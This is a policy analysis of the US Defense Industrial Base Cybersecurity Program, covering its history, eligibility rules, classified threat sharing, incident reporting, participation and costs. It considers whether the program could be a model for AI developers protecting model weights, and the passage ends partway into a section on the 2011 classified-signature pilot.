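# The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program as a model for sharing classified threat information with AI developers

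## What the program is and why it was created

The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program is a voluntary arrangement between the US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since 2025, and the companies that work for it. The department gives the companies information about the hackers who target them, some of it classified, and the companies report back on the attacks they see. The program has had a basis in federal regulation (32 CFR Part 236) since 2012, but the sharing began about five years earlier. More than 1,300 companies take part, according to 2026 government slides for an event by AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association.

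### Defense data on ordinary networks

The United States buys most of its weapons from private companies, which keep the designs on their own computers. In its current rule, the Department of Defense (2024) defines the defense industrial base as the worldwide complex of government and private organizations that can research, design, produce and maintain military systems and their parts. The base includes the makers of fighter aircraft and many small suppliers.

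Contractors handle some classified information, which the government marks Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because it judges that its release would damage national security. Contractors must keep this information on separate, approved systems. But a lot of sensitive material is unclassified. *Cyber Security in Defense Acquisition Programs*, a memorandum by the Department of Defense's acquisition chief from some time after May 2008, defined controlled unclassified information as information that does not meet the standard for classification but that law or policy still protects from disclosure.

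The program exists to protect covered defense information, which contractors receive from the Department of Defense or produce for it and must safeguard. The program's first rule (Department of Defense, 2012) included, for example, export-controlled technical data and details that a hostile intelligence service could combine to learn something important. All of this can be on the same network that a company's staff use for email and the web.

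The worry about aggregation was practical. John Grimes, then the department's chief information officer, told contractors in 2007 that intruders were taking a significant amount of weapons data from their systems. He said the data became highly classified once someone aggregated it, according to Aviation Today's *Assuring Information* (2007).

In the best-known early case, Lockheed Martin told government investigators in 2006 about a suspicious intrusion into an unclassified network that handled data on the F-35 fighter (Nakashima, 2009, *Defense Dept., Industry Join to Protect Data*, Washington Post). The Air Force, worried about its other aircraft, widened the investigation to the F-22 but found no evidence that anyone had stolen F-22 data. Nakashima's sources said unclassified design and maintenance data is useful to spies because it makes countermeasures against the aircraft easier to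 develop.

The F-35 breach alone does not explain why the program was created. Participants told Nextgov that no single incident had prompted it (*Defense contractors receive classified information on hacker threats*, 2009). The article also points to a June 2007 attack on the Pentagon's own computers, whose breadth surprised senior officials. Press reports attributed that attack to the Chinese military.

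The total amount of data contractors lost is hard to determine. In August 2011, William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, said they had lost terabytes over the past decade (Miles, 2011, *Sharing Intelligence Helps Contractors Strengthen Cyber Defenses*). Some of it was mundane, such as specifications for small parts of tanks and submarines, but a great deal concerned aircraft electronics, surveillance technology, satellite communications and network security. Nakashima also gave an estimate of at least $100 billion worth of data in two years, but it deserves little weight because it combines what the data cost to produce with what it was worth to adversaries, and Nakashima named no source for it.

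The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Strategy 2024* (2024) attributes the theft to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, along with criminal and extremist groups.

A company facing attackers like these knows what its staff notice on its own network. The government can see much more because it defends the military's networks against some of the same groups, hears from other victims, and has the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Yet little of this knowledge reached the companies. Nakashima found that intelligence and law enforcement agencies were reluctant to release threat data they considered classified. Companies also had reasons not to disclose breaches. Nextgov reported that executives feared bad press and thought they might lose future contracts.

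### What the government shares

The basic unit of sharing is the threat indicator, a technical trace of an attack such as a network address, a domain name or the fingerprint of a malicious file. For example, a spy might email an infected attachment to a contractor's engineer. When the engineer opens it, a hidden program starts contacting a website that the spy controls, under an ordinary-looking domain name, to fetch instructions and deliver stolen files. If the government has learned that domain name and shares it, the contractor's security staff can search their records of past traffic for computers that have contacted the site and are therefore probably infected. They can also block the domain so that no computer on the network reaches the site again.

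A signature is a pattern that staff load into a security tool so the tool can recognize and block a known attack. For example, it might be a rule that stops any email whose attachment contains a particular sequence of bytes.

Even an attacker's domain name may need to be kept secret, because it can reveal how the government obtained it. Attackers who find their site on a government list will abandon it and register another, and they may work out which of their communications someone intercepted. The Department of Defense also noted in the 2012 rule that attackers might already be inside the contractor's network, where they could read the warning about themselves. The rule therefore required companies to limit who could see the information.

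In a fact sheet of May 11, 2012, the Department of Defense said that participating companies receive unclassified threat indicators and classified information about the context of those indicators. This split lets technicians load the indicators into their tools without handling anything classified. Colleagues with the right clearance can read the context, which may cover who is behind an attack and how they operate. Companies choose whether to use any of it.

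The government clears both people and companies. It clears a person to see classified information after a background investigation. It clears a company by granting a facility clearance, which makes the company eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the department, issues facility clearances and monitors the companies that hold them. A cleared contractor is a company that holds a facility clearance for defense work.

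The program uses government threat information, some of it classified, to protect contractors' unclassified networks. Separate rules cover the systems on which contractors keep classified material.

Information also flows from the companies to the government, and through the government to other companies. In a 2009 exchange that Nakashima described, a defense company told the department in the morning that someone had probed its network. Government analysts found the same malicious code at several other companies, and at 2:42 that afternoon one analyst emailed an alert to 28 of the largest contractors. Reports that drew on classified data, however, took three weeks on average, partly because the agencies that had supplied the information first had to agree to its release. A Boeing vice president told Nakashima that this needed to be "a lot quicker."

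### Who does what

The department's chief information officer oversees the program and its policy. A program management office under that official is the companies' overall point of contact.

The department's Cyber Crime Center, or DC3, runs the program day to day, along with a digital forensics laboratory and a training academy. The Secretary of the Air Force maintains, funds and staffs the center, according to the Department of War's *DoW Cyber Crime Center (DC3)*. Within DC3, companies deal mostly with a unit called DCISE, short for DoD–Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment. Its analysts take in incident reports, examine malicious software, write threat reports and meet the companies' own analysts. Some of what they send out is classified information that they have had downgraded, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Defense Industrial Base Collaborative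 Information Sharing Environment Overview*. When they pass on what a company has told them, they leave out its name unless the company agrees otherwise. The AFCEA slides list 1,260 threat reports and similar products in fiscal 2025, and 131,000 indicators.

DCISE also receives the reports that defense contractors must file about cyber incidents affecting covered defense information. This requirement is separate from the program and applies to contractors whether or not they have joined it.

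The NSA contributes intelligence. The Department of Defense's internal policy *Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cyber Security/Information Assurance (CS/IA) Activities* (2010) made the agency's director responsible for supporting DCISE and helping to assess the damage from intrusions. The agency now also works with contractors directly. Its *DIB Cybersecurity Services* include a filter that stops a company's computers from connecting to known malicious domains, drawing on non-public indicators from the agency's own interception work. Contractors pay nothing for these services, sign up for them separately, and take on no duty to report incidents to the NSA.

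### From pilot to regulation

Department documents fix the main dates of 2008 and 2010. For 2007 the evidence is press reports and one spokesman's email, and on one point the reports conflict. Nakashima dates a classified briefing for the top executives of major contractors to August 2007. Nextgov has officials giving chief executives temporary clearances for a briefing of this kind in mid-2008, after which, one outside expert joked, they came out with white hair. There may have been two briefings. The outline is otherwise fairly clear:

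- Early 2007: the Air Force started a partnership with about a dozen companies that worked on the F-35 and F-22. Nakashima calls it the nucleus of what followed.
- September 2007: the department set up a Defense Industrial Base Cyber Security Task Force, as its spokesman told Goldman (2009), in *DoD security outreach program will expand this year*.
- February 1, 2008: DCISE began operations, by the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *DC3 History*. A later press release from the DoD Cyber Crime Center puts the number of partner companies at the start at 16.
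- May 5, 2009: Robert Lentz, the official in charge, was still calling the arrangement a pilot in testimony to Congress, which the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Cybersecurity* (2010) reproduces.
- January 29, 2010: the department made the sharing of threat information with contractors, "unclassified and classified," its formal policy. A directive of March 1 from the Department of Defense (2010) made DC3 the operational focal point.
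- June 2011: Lynn publicly outlined a trial, reported by Banusiewicz, in *Lynn outlines new cybersecurity effort*, in which companies or their internet providers used classified threat information to block attacks.
- May 11, 2012: the department published the rule that created Part 236 and opened the program to cleared contractors able to safeguard classified information. It finished revising the rule in October 2013.
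- October 2, 2015: after Congress had passed new requirements for incident reporting, a second rule widened the program to all cleared contractors. The final version followed in October 2016.
- March 12, 2024: a third rule, in force since April 11 of that year, admitted contractors without a facility clearance if they run an unclassified system that handles covered defense information.

Before 2012, no public regulation governed the program, but companies were already signing written agreements with the department. According to Nextgov, it had taken a year to work out a legal arrangement that let both sides share information in confidence.

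### The question for AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a problem similar to the one defense contractors faced in 2007. A developer's most valuable possession is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The weights are stored on commercial computers and are not normally classified. The intelligence services that targeted aircraft designs have a similar motive to target the weights, and the government may well know things about those services that the developers do not.

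The program is an imperfect model for AI developers, though. Lentz justified it in 2009 by saying that the data at risk belonged to the department, and its rules are still written for companies with defense contracts. An AI developer owns its model weights, whether or not it also sells to the military. Would the same arrangement help AI developers, and how much of it would work without a defense contract?

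## Who may join and how classified information reaches a company

Under the current rule, only Department of Defense contractors may join the program. A contractor is anyone outside the government who has accepted any type of agreement to provide the department with research, supplies or services, including subcontractors. The company must also own or operate an unclassified computer system that processes, stores or transmits covered defense information, and it must sign a Framework Agreement, the standard agreement with the government that sets the terms of sharing.

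That gets a company into the unclassified part of the program. To receive classified threat information electronically, it must meet several more conditions, most of which were once required for joining.

### How the conditions changed

In 2012 the Department of Defense required every member to have an active facility clearance, approved storage for information classified at least Secret, and access to the department's secure voice and data systems (Department of Defense, 2012). Each company also needed a communications-security (COMSEC) account, which the NSA administers, to hold government encryption equipment. The department estimated that 2,650 contractors were eligible.

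The department relaxed these requirements in October 2015. Under the interim rule in the Federal Register (2015), any cleared contractor could join, even one without approved storage for Secret documents. Such companies exist because a contractor's cleared staff may do all their classified work at a government site. A company needed the storage, the COMSEC account and the secure systems only if it wanted to receive classified threat information electronically.

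In 2024 the Department of Defense stopped requiring companies to have a facility clearance to join the program. It explained that 45% of the companies that applied in 2022 had been ineligible, and that smaller contractors, which have less to spend on security, may give attackers a way in.

| Condition | 2012 | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | To join | To join | For classified electronic delivery |
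| Approved storage for Secret information | To join | For classified electronic delivery | For classified electronic delivery |
| COMSEC account | To join | For classified electronic delivery | For classified electronic delivery |
| Secure government voice and data systems | To join | For classified electronic delivery | For classified electronic delivery |
| Unclassified system with covered defense information | To join | Not a condition | To join |
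| Framework Agreement | To join | To join | To join |

An uncleared company can now join the program, but it still cannot take part in the classified portion, and membership does not help it get a clearance. To receive classified information, a company must "have or acquire" a COMSEC account, but its facility clearance must be an "existing" one. The employees who read the material also need personal clearances.

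The four conditions apply only to electronic delivery of classified information. A cleared company without the equipment could presumably still receive a classified report on paper or in a briefing if it followed the general regulations for classified material. Part 236 has no separate procedure for paper or oral delivery and leaves the methods of transmission to the department.

The requirement to hold covered defense information also excludes some companies that the military depends on. One commenter on the 2024 rule objected that it left out contractors who provide "operationally critical support", such as airlift and sealift, unless they had covered defense information on their systems. The department did not change the rule but said it would refer ineligible applicants to other government agencies. Eligibility depends on the kind of data a company holds, not on how much damage losing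 that data would do. An AI developer could sell the department a chatbot and still be ineligible because it holds no covered defense information, however valuable its model weights are.

### How a company joins

Joining is free and mostly paperwork. The steps are as follows:

1. The company applies online through DIBNet, the program's web portal. The Department of Defense estimates that this takes 20 minutes of staff time.
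2. The department verifies that the company is eligible.
3. The company then receives the Framework Agreement to review and sign. In 2012 the department expected a senior official such as its chief information officer to sign for the government, and the company's own chief information officer or an equivalent to sign for the company.
4. The company names its points of contact and states their citizenship. If it wants classified information, it also gives details of their clearances. The government confirms these details before a contact may act for the company.
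5. The contacts use their DIBNet access to download threat reports and data files, or connect the company's own software to the portal to fetch the data automatically. The department also invites new members to an orientation session and existing ones to quarterly meetings.

In 2012 the department wanted a company's contacts to include the chief executive, the general counsel and the chief privacy officer, along with the security staff. Until 2024 the rule gave three to ten contacts as typical. The department removed that range because large companies may want more contacts and small ones fewer.

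Only companies that have passed verification can see the Framework Agreement. A commenter asked the department to post a copy so that contractors could check whether they could meet its terms before applying, but the department pointed to its public fact sheets instead. The main terms are still clear because the agreement must implement Part 236. Either side can limit its participation or leave at any time. A member that acts on the information it receives does so at its own risk and expense.

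Many small companies pay an outside firm to run their network security. The firm can also receive the program's threat information, but the company must first identify the firm to the government and get permission, and the firm must sign a binding agreement to follow the same restrictions.

### From a classified report to a blocked connection

Two hypothetical companies, Aldergate Avionics and Pinecrest Castings, have joined the program. Aldergate designs radar components and has a Secret facility clearance, approved storage, a COMSEC account and a connection to the department's secure systems. Pinecrest, one of its suppliers, has forty employees who make metal housings from Aldergate's drawings. Pinecrest has no clearance, but the drawings on its office network are covered defense information.

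Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts a hacking group's messages. It learns that the group has registered a domain name similar to a trade fair's and plans to use it against radar suppliers. The agency writes a Secret report containing the domain name, details of who the group is and how it operates, and some indication of how the agency found out.

An analyst at DCISE, the unit that runs the program's daily operations, cannot simply post this on DIBNet. A new document that repeats classified information has to carry the classification over, a step called derivative classification. The program has a security classification guide for this purpose, and the Department of Defense marks all of the program's documents in accordance with it. The guide is a separate document, so the rule does not show exactly which details it treats as classified. But the analyst has to sort the report's contents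 in roughly this way:

- The analyst withholds how the agency found out. Neither company needs it to defend itself, and a leak could cost the agency its source.
- The description of the group stays Secret. The analyst can send it over the secure systems to Aldergate, where cleared employees may read it.
- The domain name is useful only if technicians can load it into ordinary tools. DCISE therefore asks the agency to downgrade it, which here means releasing it as unclassified. If the agency agrees, the analyst marks the domain name as controlled unclassified information and posts it on DIBNet for both companies.

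A technician at Pinecrest blocks the domain at the company's firewall and searches the past month's traffic for it. The next morning, an employee clicks the link in an email about the trade fair, and the firewall blocks the connection.

Aldergate does the same, and one of its cleared analysts also reads in the Secret report what the group usually tries after a failed email. This may help the analyst decide which incidents deserve attention first, but the analyst is not allowed to copy the report's details into a tool on the unclassified network.

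If the agency refuses to release the domain name, Pinecrest gets nothing. Aldergate's analyst can read the name on the secure system but cannot load it into the company's ordinary firewall, because that would put classified information on an unclassified network. If the report is Top Secret, Aldergate cannot receive it either, because the company is cleared only to Secret.

| | Aldergate (cleared) | Pinecrest (uncleared) |
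|---|---|---|
| The domain name, once unclassified | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymized reports of attacks on other members | Yes | Yes |
| Analysis of malicious software and advice on repairs | Yes | Yes |
| The Secret description of the group | Yes, for cleared staff | No |
| The domain name, if it stays Secret | To read, but not to load into an ordinary firewall | No |
| How the agency found out | No | No |

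Most of the practical protection in this example comes from the downgraded domain name, which both companies get. The clearance helps Aldergate understand its attacker better. The clearance would make a larger difference if Aldergate could use indicators that are still classified to block attacks, which requires special arrangements. One is Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, a Homeland Security program designed to offer protection based on classified indicators. The current rule allows every member to use it.

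The downgrading also takes time. Nakashima's figure of three weeks for reports that drew on classified data dates from 2009 and may no longer hold. Part 236 sets no deadline for the government. The two sides agree to share "in a timely and secure manner", and the department decides what that means for its own reports.

### Limits on use

The Department of Defense restricts even the unclassified threat information. Under the current rule, a company may use it only on systems in the United States that handle covered defense information, or on US networks that provide operationally critical support. Read literally, the rule would stop Aldergate from loading the domain name into the firewall of a separate network for its civilian business. It would also stop an AI developer that had joined from using the information to protect servers that held its model weights but no defense data. The department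 can give written permission for wider use.

Inside the company, only US citizens who need the information may have it, and the company must be able to send it to them in encrypted form. The government can make exceptions for particular foreign employees or overseas systems if the company shows that it can protect the information in those cases. The company may not share the information with outsiders without authorization, even if they have a clearance. For example, Aldergate could not forward the domain name to a supplier that had not joined.

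Members may not sell the information or build it into their products. When a company leaves the program or stops being a defense contractor, it must return or destroy the information, as the government directs.

### What companies send back

The program encourages members to report suspicious activity even when the attack failed. If Pinecrest reports the trade-fair email, DCISE may find a second malicious domain in it and warn the other members. For its cost estimates, the Department of Defense assumes that a member sends about five such reports a year and spends two hours on each.

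Before DCISE shares what it has learned from a company, it must remove the company's name and any details that together could identify the company, such as a description of the weapons program and the location of a plant. A warning about "a maker of radar housings in northern Ohio" could let Pinecrest's competitors guess who had the problem. The Department of Defense also protects personal data, trade secrets and other commercially sensitive information, which companies should mark themselves where they can.

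A reporting company is anonymous mainly to other companies. The government knows who sent the report, and the rule allows it to release identifying information outside the department to help diagnose or stop an attack, to support a criminal or counterintelligence investigation, to warn organizations whose work the attack may affect, or for national security more generally. It should release only as much as the purpose requires. Contractors who work on the reports for the government must sign nondisclosure agreements, and a company whose information they leak can sue them for damages.

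People can also request reports under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that gives the public access to government records. In the 2012 and 2015 rules, the department promised to assert any exemptions that applied. In the current text, the department says only that it will notify the company of a request, although it stated in 2024 that companies' rights under the law had not changed.

### The duty to report within 72 hours

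The duty to report incidents began in 2012 as a term of the voluntary program, whose members agreed to report incidents involving covered defense information within 72 hours of discovery. Congress then passed laws that required defense contractors to report. The interim rule in the Federal Register put those laws into effect in October 2015 by requiring the duty in every type of agreement that involves either operationally critical support or covered defense information on a contractor's systems.

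The trigger is broad. The current rule from the Department of Defense defines a cyber incident as an action through computer networks that compromises a system or its information, or has an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on them. A contractor that discovers one has to do the following:

- Review its network for signs that someone has compromised covered defense information, and identify the computers, data and user accounts affected.
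- Report to the department through DIBNet within 72 hours of discovery.
- Send any malicious software it has isolated to DC3, the department's Cyber Crime Center, for analysis.
- Keep copies of the affected systems, along with the relevant records of network traffic, for at least 90 days after the report, so that the department can ask for them.
- Give the department access to further information or equipment if it needs them for a forensic analysis.

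A subcontractor such as Pinecrest reports directly to the department. It also notifies the company it works for and passes on the report's reference number. In 2015 the department estimated that each report would take seven hours. At the time, contractors also needed a digital certificate that cost about $175 a year. They can now register instead through the system they already use to request payment.

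In the example, the blocked click at Pinecrest would probably not require a report, because the computer never reached the hackers' site. If the technician found a successful connection from the week before, the 72-hour reporting period would start.

Because non-members have the same duty, the department would hear about most serious breaches of its data even without the voluntary program, if contractors detect them and obey the rule. Members can also give it early signs of attacks that failed or that hit other data. Companies get the threat information in return for joining.

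### Legal protection and the 2015 Sharing Act

Executives may worry that a report to the government will be used in a lawsuit or reach a regulator. Part 236 covers confidentiality but contains no general protection from liability. For mandatory reports, that protection comes from two statutes underlying the rule, 10 U.S.C. 391 and 393. The Department of Defense also states that joining is not intended to give a company an unfair advantage or disadvantage in competing for contracts.

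A broader law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Sharing Act), protects companies in every industry from liability when they share threat indicators with the federal government or each other. This includes antitrust liability, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Competitors who exchange information might otherwise worry about accusations of collusion. The Act also exempts the shared information from public-records requests and lets companies share it without giving up legal privileges, such as the confidentiality of their lawyers' advice, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains. It limits how regulators may use the information and authorizes companies to monitor networks and operate defensive measures, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends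 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*.

The Act is in force as of December 5, 2026, but it is due to expire on December 11. Its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025. Congress has since renewed it for short periods, and it has lapsed twice. The first lapse lasted six weeks, and the second ran from the end of January 2026 to early February, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). A spending law that President Trump signed on February 3 renewed the Act until September 30 and backdated the renewal to the original expiry (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, on the law firm Wiley's website). A stopgap funding bill in September extended the Act to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

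Congress may extend the Act briefly again. It needs a new funding measure by the same date to avoid a government shutdown. It had not passed one by November 30, when Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that lawmakers were discussing a stopgap until February or March. Earlier stopgaps also extended the Act, but the next one might not.

A long extension is harder to pass. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defense policy bill would renew the Act for ten years and the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if it comes with provisions against government pressure on online speech. That dispute is about the past conduct of the federal cybersecurity agency, also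 called CISA, and has little to do with sharing threat indicators.

The program can continue if the Act expires again, because it has its own regulation and agreements and ran for years before Congress passed the Act. Expiration would affect companies that share information with each other or with civilian agencies more, including AI developers without defense contracts.

How much they would change their behavior is uncertain. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing despite the lack of a long-term renewal. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting or expanding information sharing.

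Daniel also wants Congress to update the Act for AI. He thinks its definitions of what companies may share could arguably cover much of what AI companies need, but would be clearer if they mentioned threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. An attacker can do this without breaking into the developer's network or taking the weights, so there may be no malicious file or domain name to report.

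## How many companies take part

In May 2026 about 1,300 of at most 80,000 eligible companies belonged to the program, or under 2%. In early 2024 the share was about 8%, even though the program had fewer members then. The share fell because the department widened eligibility much faster than companies joined.

The Department of Defense estimated that 2,650 companies were eligible for the program in 2012, 8,500 in 2015 and 12,000 in 2022. In 2024 it dropped the clearance requirement, which made as many as 68,000 more companies eligible.

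| | Eligible companies | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, old rule | 12,000 | About 1,000 | 1,000 ÷ 12,000 = 8.3% |
| April 2024, new rule | At most 80,000 | About 1,000 | 1,000 ÷ 80,000 = 1.3% |
| May 2026 | At most 80,000 | About 1,300 | 1,300 ÷ 80,000 = 1.6% |

The true share is probably higher than 1.6%, because 80,000 is the department's maximum estimate of how many contractors must report cyber incidents under a standard contract clause. A company can have the clause in its contract without ever receiving the covered defense information that membership requires. In 2024 the department was still working on a way to count the companies that hold this information. If half of the 80,000 qualified, the share in 2026 would be 3.3%.

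The number of members is also approximate. In *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*, DCISE's director, Terry Kalka, put it at more than 1,300 in 2026. The DoD Cyber Crime Center mentioned more than 1,200 in an announcement that spring, and its *Report a Cyber Incident* page gives "1,100+" for contractors and government bodies combined. The lower figures may be out of date.

The program has grown a lot since 2008, when it had 16 companies. ExecutiveGov's *DCISE Reaches 1K Voluntary Partners for Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program* repeats DC3's figure of average growth of 24% a year. That cannot be the average for the whole period, since 16 companies growing by 24% a year would have reached only about 500 by 2024. The actual average was closer to 30%, mostly because the program started so small.

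### Applications and the forecast

Companies submitted 80 applications in 2016 and 266 in 2022, but much of the increase came from companies that were not eligible to join. The ineligible share rose from about 10% to 45% of applications. Eligible applications roughly doubled, from about 72 to about 146, while ineligible ones rose from about 8 to about 120.

This was good evidence that uncleared contractors wanted to join, but weaker evidence for the department's forecast of how many would. The program had been growing each year by just over 1% of eligible companies, or about 120 new members out of 12,000. The department applied the same 1% to 80,000 companies and forecast 800 new members a year, three times the total number of applications it had received in 2022. It expected growth to level off once 10% of eligible companies, or 8,000, had joined.

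The calculation assumes that a small supplier without a clearance is about as likely to join as a cleared contractor. But cleared contractors already have security staff and regular dealings with the department. Many small suppliers may never have heard of the program.

The department forecast 1,780 members in the first year under the new rule, 2,580 in the second and 8,000 by the ninth. The second year ended in April 2026, and a month later the program had about 1,300 members, about half the forecast for that year. It had gained about 300 members in two years, about a fifth of the 1,600 the department had expected. That gain of about 150 a year is close to the number of eligible companies that applied in 2022, before the department changed the rule.

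In November 2024, the Department of Defense was still using its forecast of 8,000 participating companies to estimate the paperwork for applicants in *DoD's Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Program Point of Contact Information* (2024).

### The pause in admissions

The program admitted nobody for part of those two years. Pat Host (2026), in *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program*, interviewed Kalka that May and reported that DC3 wanted to add members after a "brief pause" in admissions. Host gave no reason or dates for the pause. DC3's own announcement welcomed new partners and did not mention a pause. Collins (2026) covered that announcement on April 6 in *War Department's DIB Cybersecurity Program Seeking New Industry Partners*, so admissions had probably resumed by then.

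A possible cause is the closure of DIBNet, the portal where companies applied to join. On June 5, 2025, DC3 announced that it would shut the portal down the next day to reduce costs, according to Hive Systems' *The Death of DIBNet*. ISI, another security firm, gives the same closing date in *DIBNet Portal Shutdown*. The old web address now leads to DC3's site, where contractors report incidents through a new form. Companies that want to join email a registration address. The 2024 rule still describes DIBNet as the program's main channel, and DC3 had only recently added the automated data connection that the rule mentions. In 2026 Kalka listed encrypted email as a way to send threat information and described a new automated feed as still in development.

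No source connects the closure to the pause, though. If the pause ran from June 2025 to April 2026, it lasted ten months, which is long for a pause described as brief. It may well have been shorter and had another cause, such as a staff shortage.

Even a ten-month pause would not explain most of the shortfall. Companies would still have had about 15 months to join. At the forecast pace of 800 a year, the program would have gained 1,000 members in that time, but it gained about 300.

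### What companies send back

The clearest count of members' reports is for 2016. The DoD Inspector General, in *DoD Actions to Implement the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Requirements* (2018), examined all 90 incident reports that DC3 shared that year, along with 38 summaries from which DC3 had removed the company's identity. The auditors did not separate voluntary reports from mandatory ones. If each reporting company sent five reports, as the department usually assumes, 18 companies could have produced all 90.

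The assumption of five reports comes from paperwork estimates. Federal agencies must estimate how much time the public will spend on their forms and submit the estimates to the White House budget office. The Department of Defense did this for voluntary reports in 2019, in *DoD's Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities Cyber Incident Reporting*, and in 2022, in *DoD's Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Activities Cyber Incident Reporting*. It did so again in the 2024 rule and in *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, published in November 2024.

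| Estimate | Companies reporting | Reports per company | Reports a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10,000 | 5 | 50,000 |
| 2022 | 8,500 | 5 | 42,500 |
| March 2024 (first year of the new rule) | 1,780 | 5 | 8,900 |
| November 2024 | 111 | 5 | 555 |

In 2015 the department estimated that 8,500 companies were eligible, and it seems to have assumed that all of them would both join and report. The program had far fewer members than that in 2022, so the early estimates are not credible as forecasts.

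The November 2024 figure looks more like an actual count, but the department did not explain it in the notice. If 111 is the number of members that had been reporting, about one member in nine sent anything voluntarily. Across all 1,000 members, 555 reports is about one for every two companies.

Mandatory reports are about as numerous. Contractors filed about 518 a year, according to the Department of Defense's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information, Cyber Incident Reporting, and Cloud Computing*, which bases the figure on the actual number for fiscal 2025. In 2022 the department estimated 580. In fiscal 2024 it also received 56 submissions of data or equipment to assess damage from incidents.

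If 80,000 contractors must report incidents, whether or not they are members, 518 reports is one for every 154 contractors. That seems too few given how broadly the rule defines an incident, so many contractors are probably failing to detect incidents or to report them. DC3's staff told the Inspector General that they could not ensure that members reported everything.

Besides these reports, DCISE uses government reporting, public sources and data from security tools on members' networks. This may be why its 1,260 threat products in fiscal 2025 outnumbered the voluntary and mandatory reports combined.

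### What it costs

A company pays no fee, so its main cost is staff time. The department values this at $108.92 an hour, which is twice the average wage of a security analyst, to allow for overhead and benefits. It estimates the costs for one company as follows:

- Reading the rule takes 30 minutes and costs $54.
- Applying takes 20 minutes and costs $36.
- Sending five voluntary reports takes ten hours a year and costs $1,089.
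- Attending four day-long meetings takes 32 hours a year and costs $3,485.

An active member would therefore spend about $4,700 in its first year, most of it on meetings. A company that joined and did nothing further would spend about $90. (The department's total for all companies to read the rule, $217,840, should be about twice as high. The calculation halves the hourly wage and then halves the hours as well.)

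Members also need a digital certificate to exchange encrypted email with the government. Kalka said it costs a few hundred dollars. The 2024 rule was supposed to let contractors report incidents without one, but in *DC3 and the Defense Industrial Base*, Kalka told contractors that spring that the change would not be immediate. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *DoD-Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE)* page still listed the certificate as a requirement in mid-2026.

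The department left the larger costs out of these estimates. It did not count the approved storage and encryption equipment that a company needs for classified information, or the time that technicians spend loading indicators into their tools and investigating what they find. For a small company without security staff, this work could cost far more than the paperwork.

The government's largest expense in the 2024 rule was the portal, at $5.1 million a year. That was about $5,100 for each member at the time, which may help explain why DC3 chose the portal as the place to save money. The department also expected to spend $102 in labor on each voluntary report, $34,000 a year on answering about 2,000 questions, and $49,000 on processing applications and updates in the first year. With the forecast 8,900 reports, the first-year total comes to $6.1 million. With 555 reports, it would be about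 $5.2 million, nearly all of it for the portal.

This is still well below the program's full cost. It does not cover, for example, the analysts who write threat reports from intelligence or the agencies that collect it. DC3's main support contract gives some idea of the scale. Host reports that it was worth up to $563 million over five years from June 2022. But that contract covers most of the center, including its forensic work for criminal investigations, and no published breakdown shows the program's share.

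### Size, activity and access to classified information

Lockheed Martin and a forty-employee foundry each count as one company. The members are under 2% of eligible companies, but they could hold most of the sensitive data if nearly all the largest contractors have joined. According to ExecutiveGov, the members include a considerable number of major defense contractors. The department asks applicants for their size, so it could publish a breakdown by size, but it does not appear to have done so. Kalka's slides list members' subsidiaries, security providers and supply chain partners as possible participants, but it is unclear from the slides whether each counts as a separate company.

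It is also hard to tell how many members use what they receive. A company can remain a member for years without opening a threat report. DCISE's free service that analyzes firewall logs and can block threats automatically provides a partial measure. It covered more than 350 firewalls in 2026. At one firewall per company, that would be about a quarter of the members, or less if some companies connected several. Members that do not use this service may load the indicators into their own tools.

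Portal accounts are a worse measure because one company can have many. DC3 had 881 active accounts on its unclassified portal in April 2017. It then deactivated 429 because the users had no active security clearance, which was still a requirement at the time. Some of those users had probably stopped using the portal long before.

The department does not appear to have published how many companies receive classified threat information through the program, which would be the most useful number for AI developers. The Inspector General described a separate portal for Secret information but gave no number of users, and Kalka's slides give none either. Members no longer need a clearance or secure equipment, so the number is presumably lower than the total membership, but it could be most of the members or a small minority.

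## Trials of classified signatures on company networks

A cleared contractor that receives a classified domain name can read it but cannot load it into an ordinary firewall. In 2011 the Department of Defense tested a way around this restriction in the Defense Industrial Base Cyber Pilot. Contractors or their internet carriers used classified NSA signatures to block attacks on the contractors' unclassified networks.

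The pilot is the best available test of whether classified data stops attacks that companies would otherwise miss, and its results were mixed. A senior official reported hundreds of blocked intrusions, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University concluded that the NSA had supplied few signatures the companies did not already know. Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, which later offered similar protection to other industries, grew slowly and also had problems with data quality.

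### How the pilot worked

The Department of Defense planned a voluntary 90-day trial with about 20 contractors and ran it with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), as Miles reported in August 2011.

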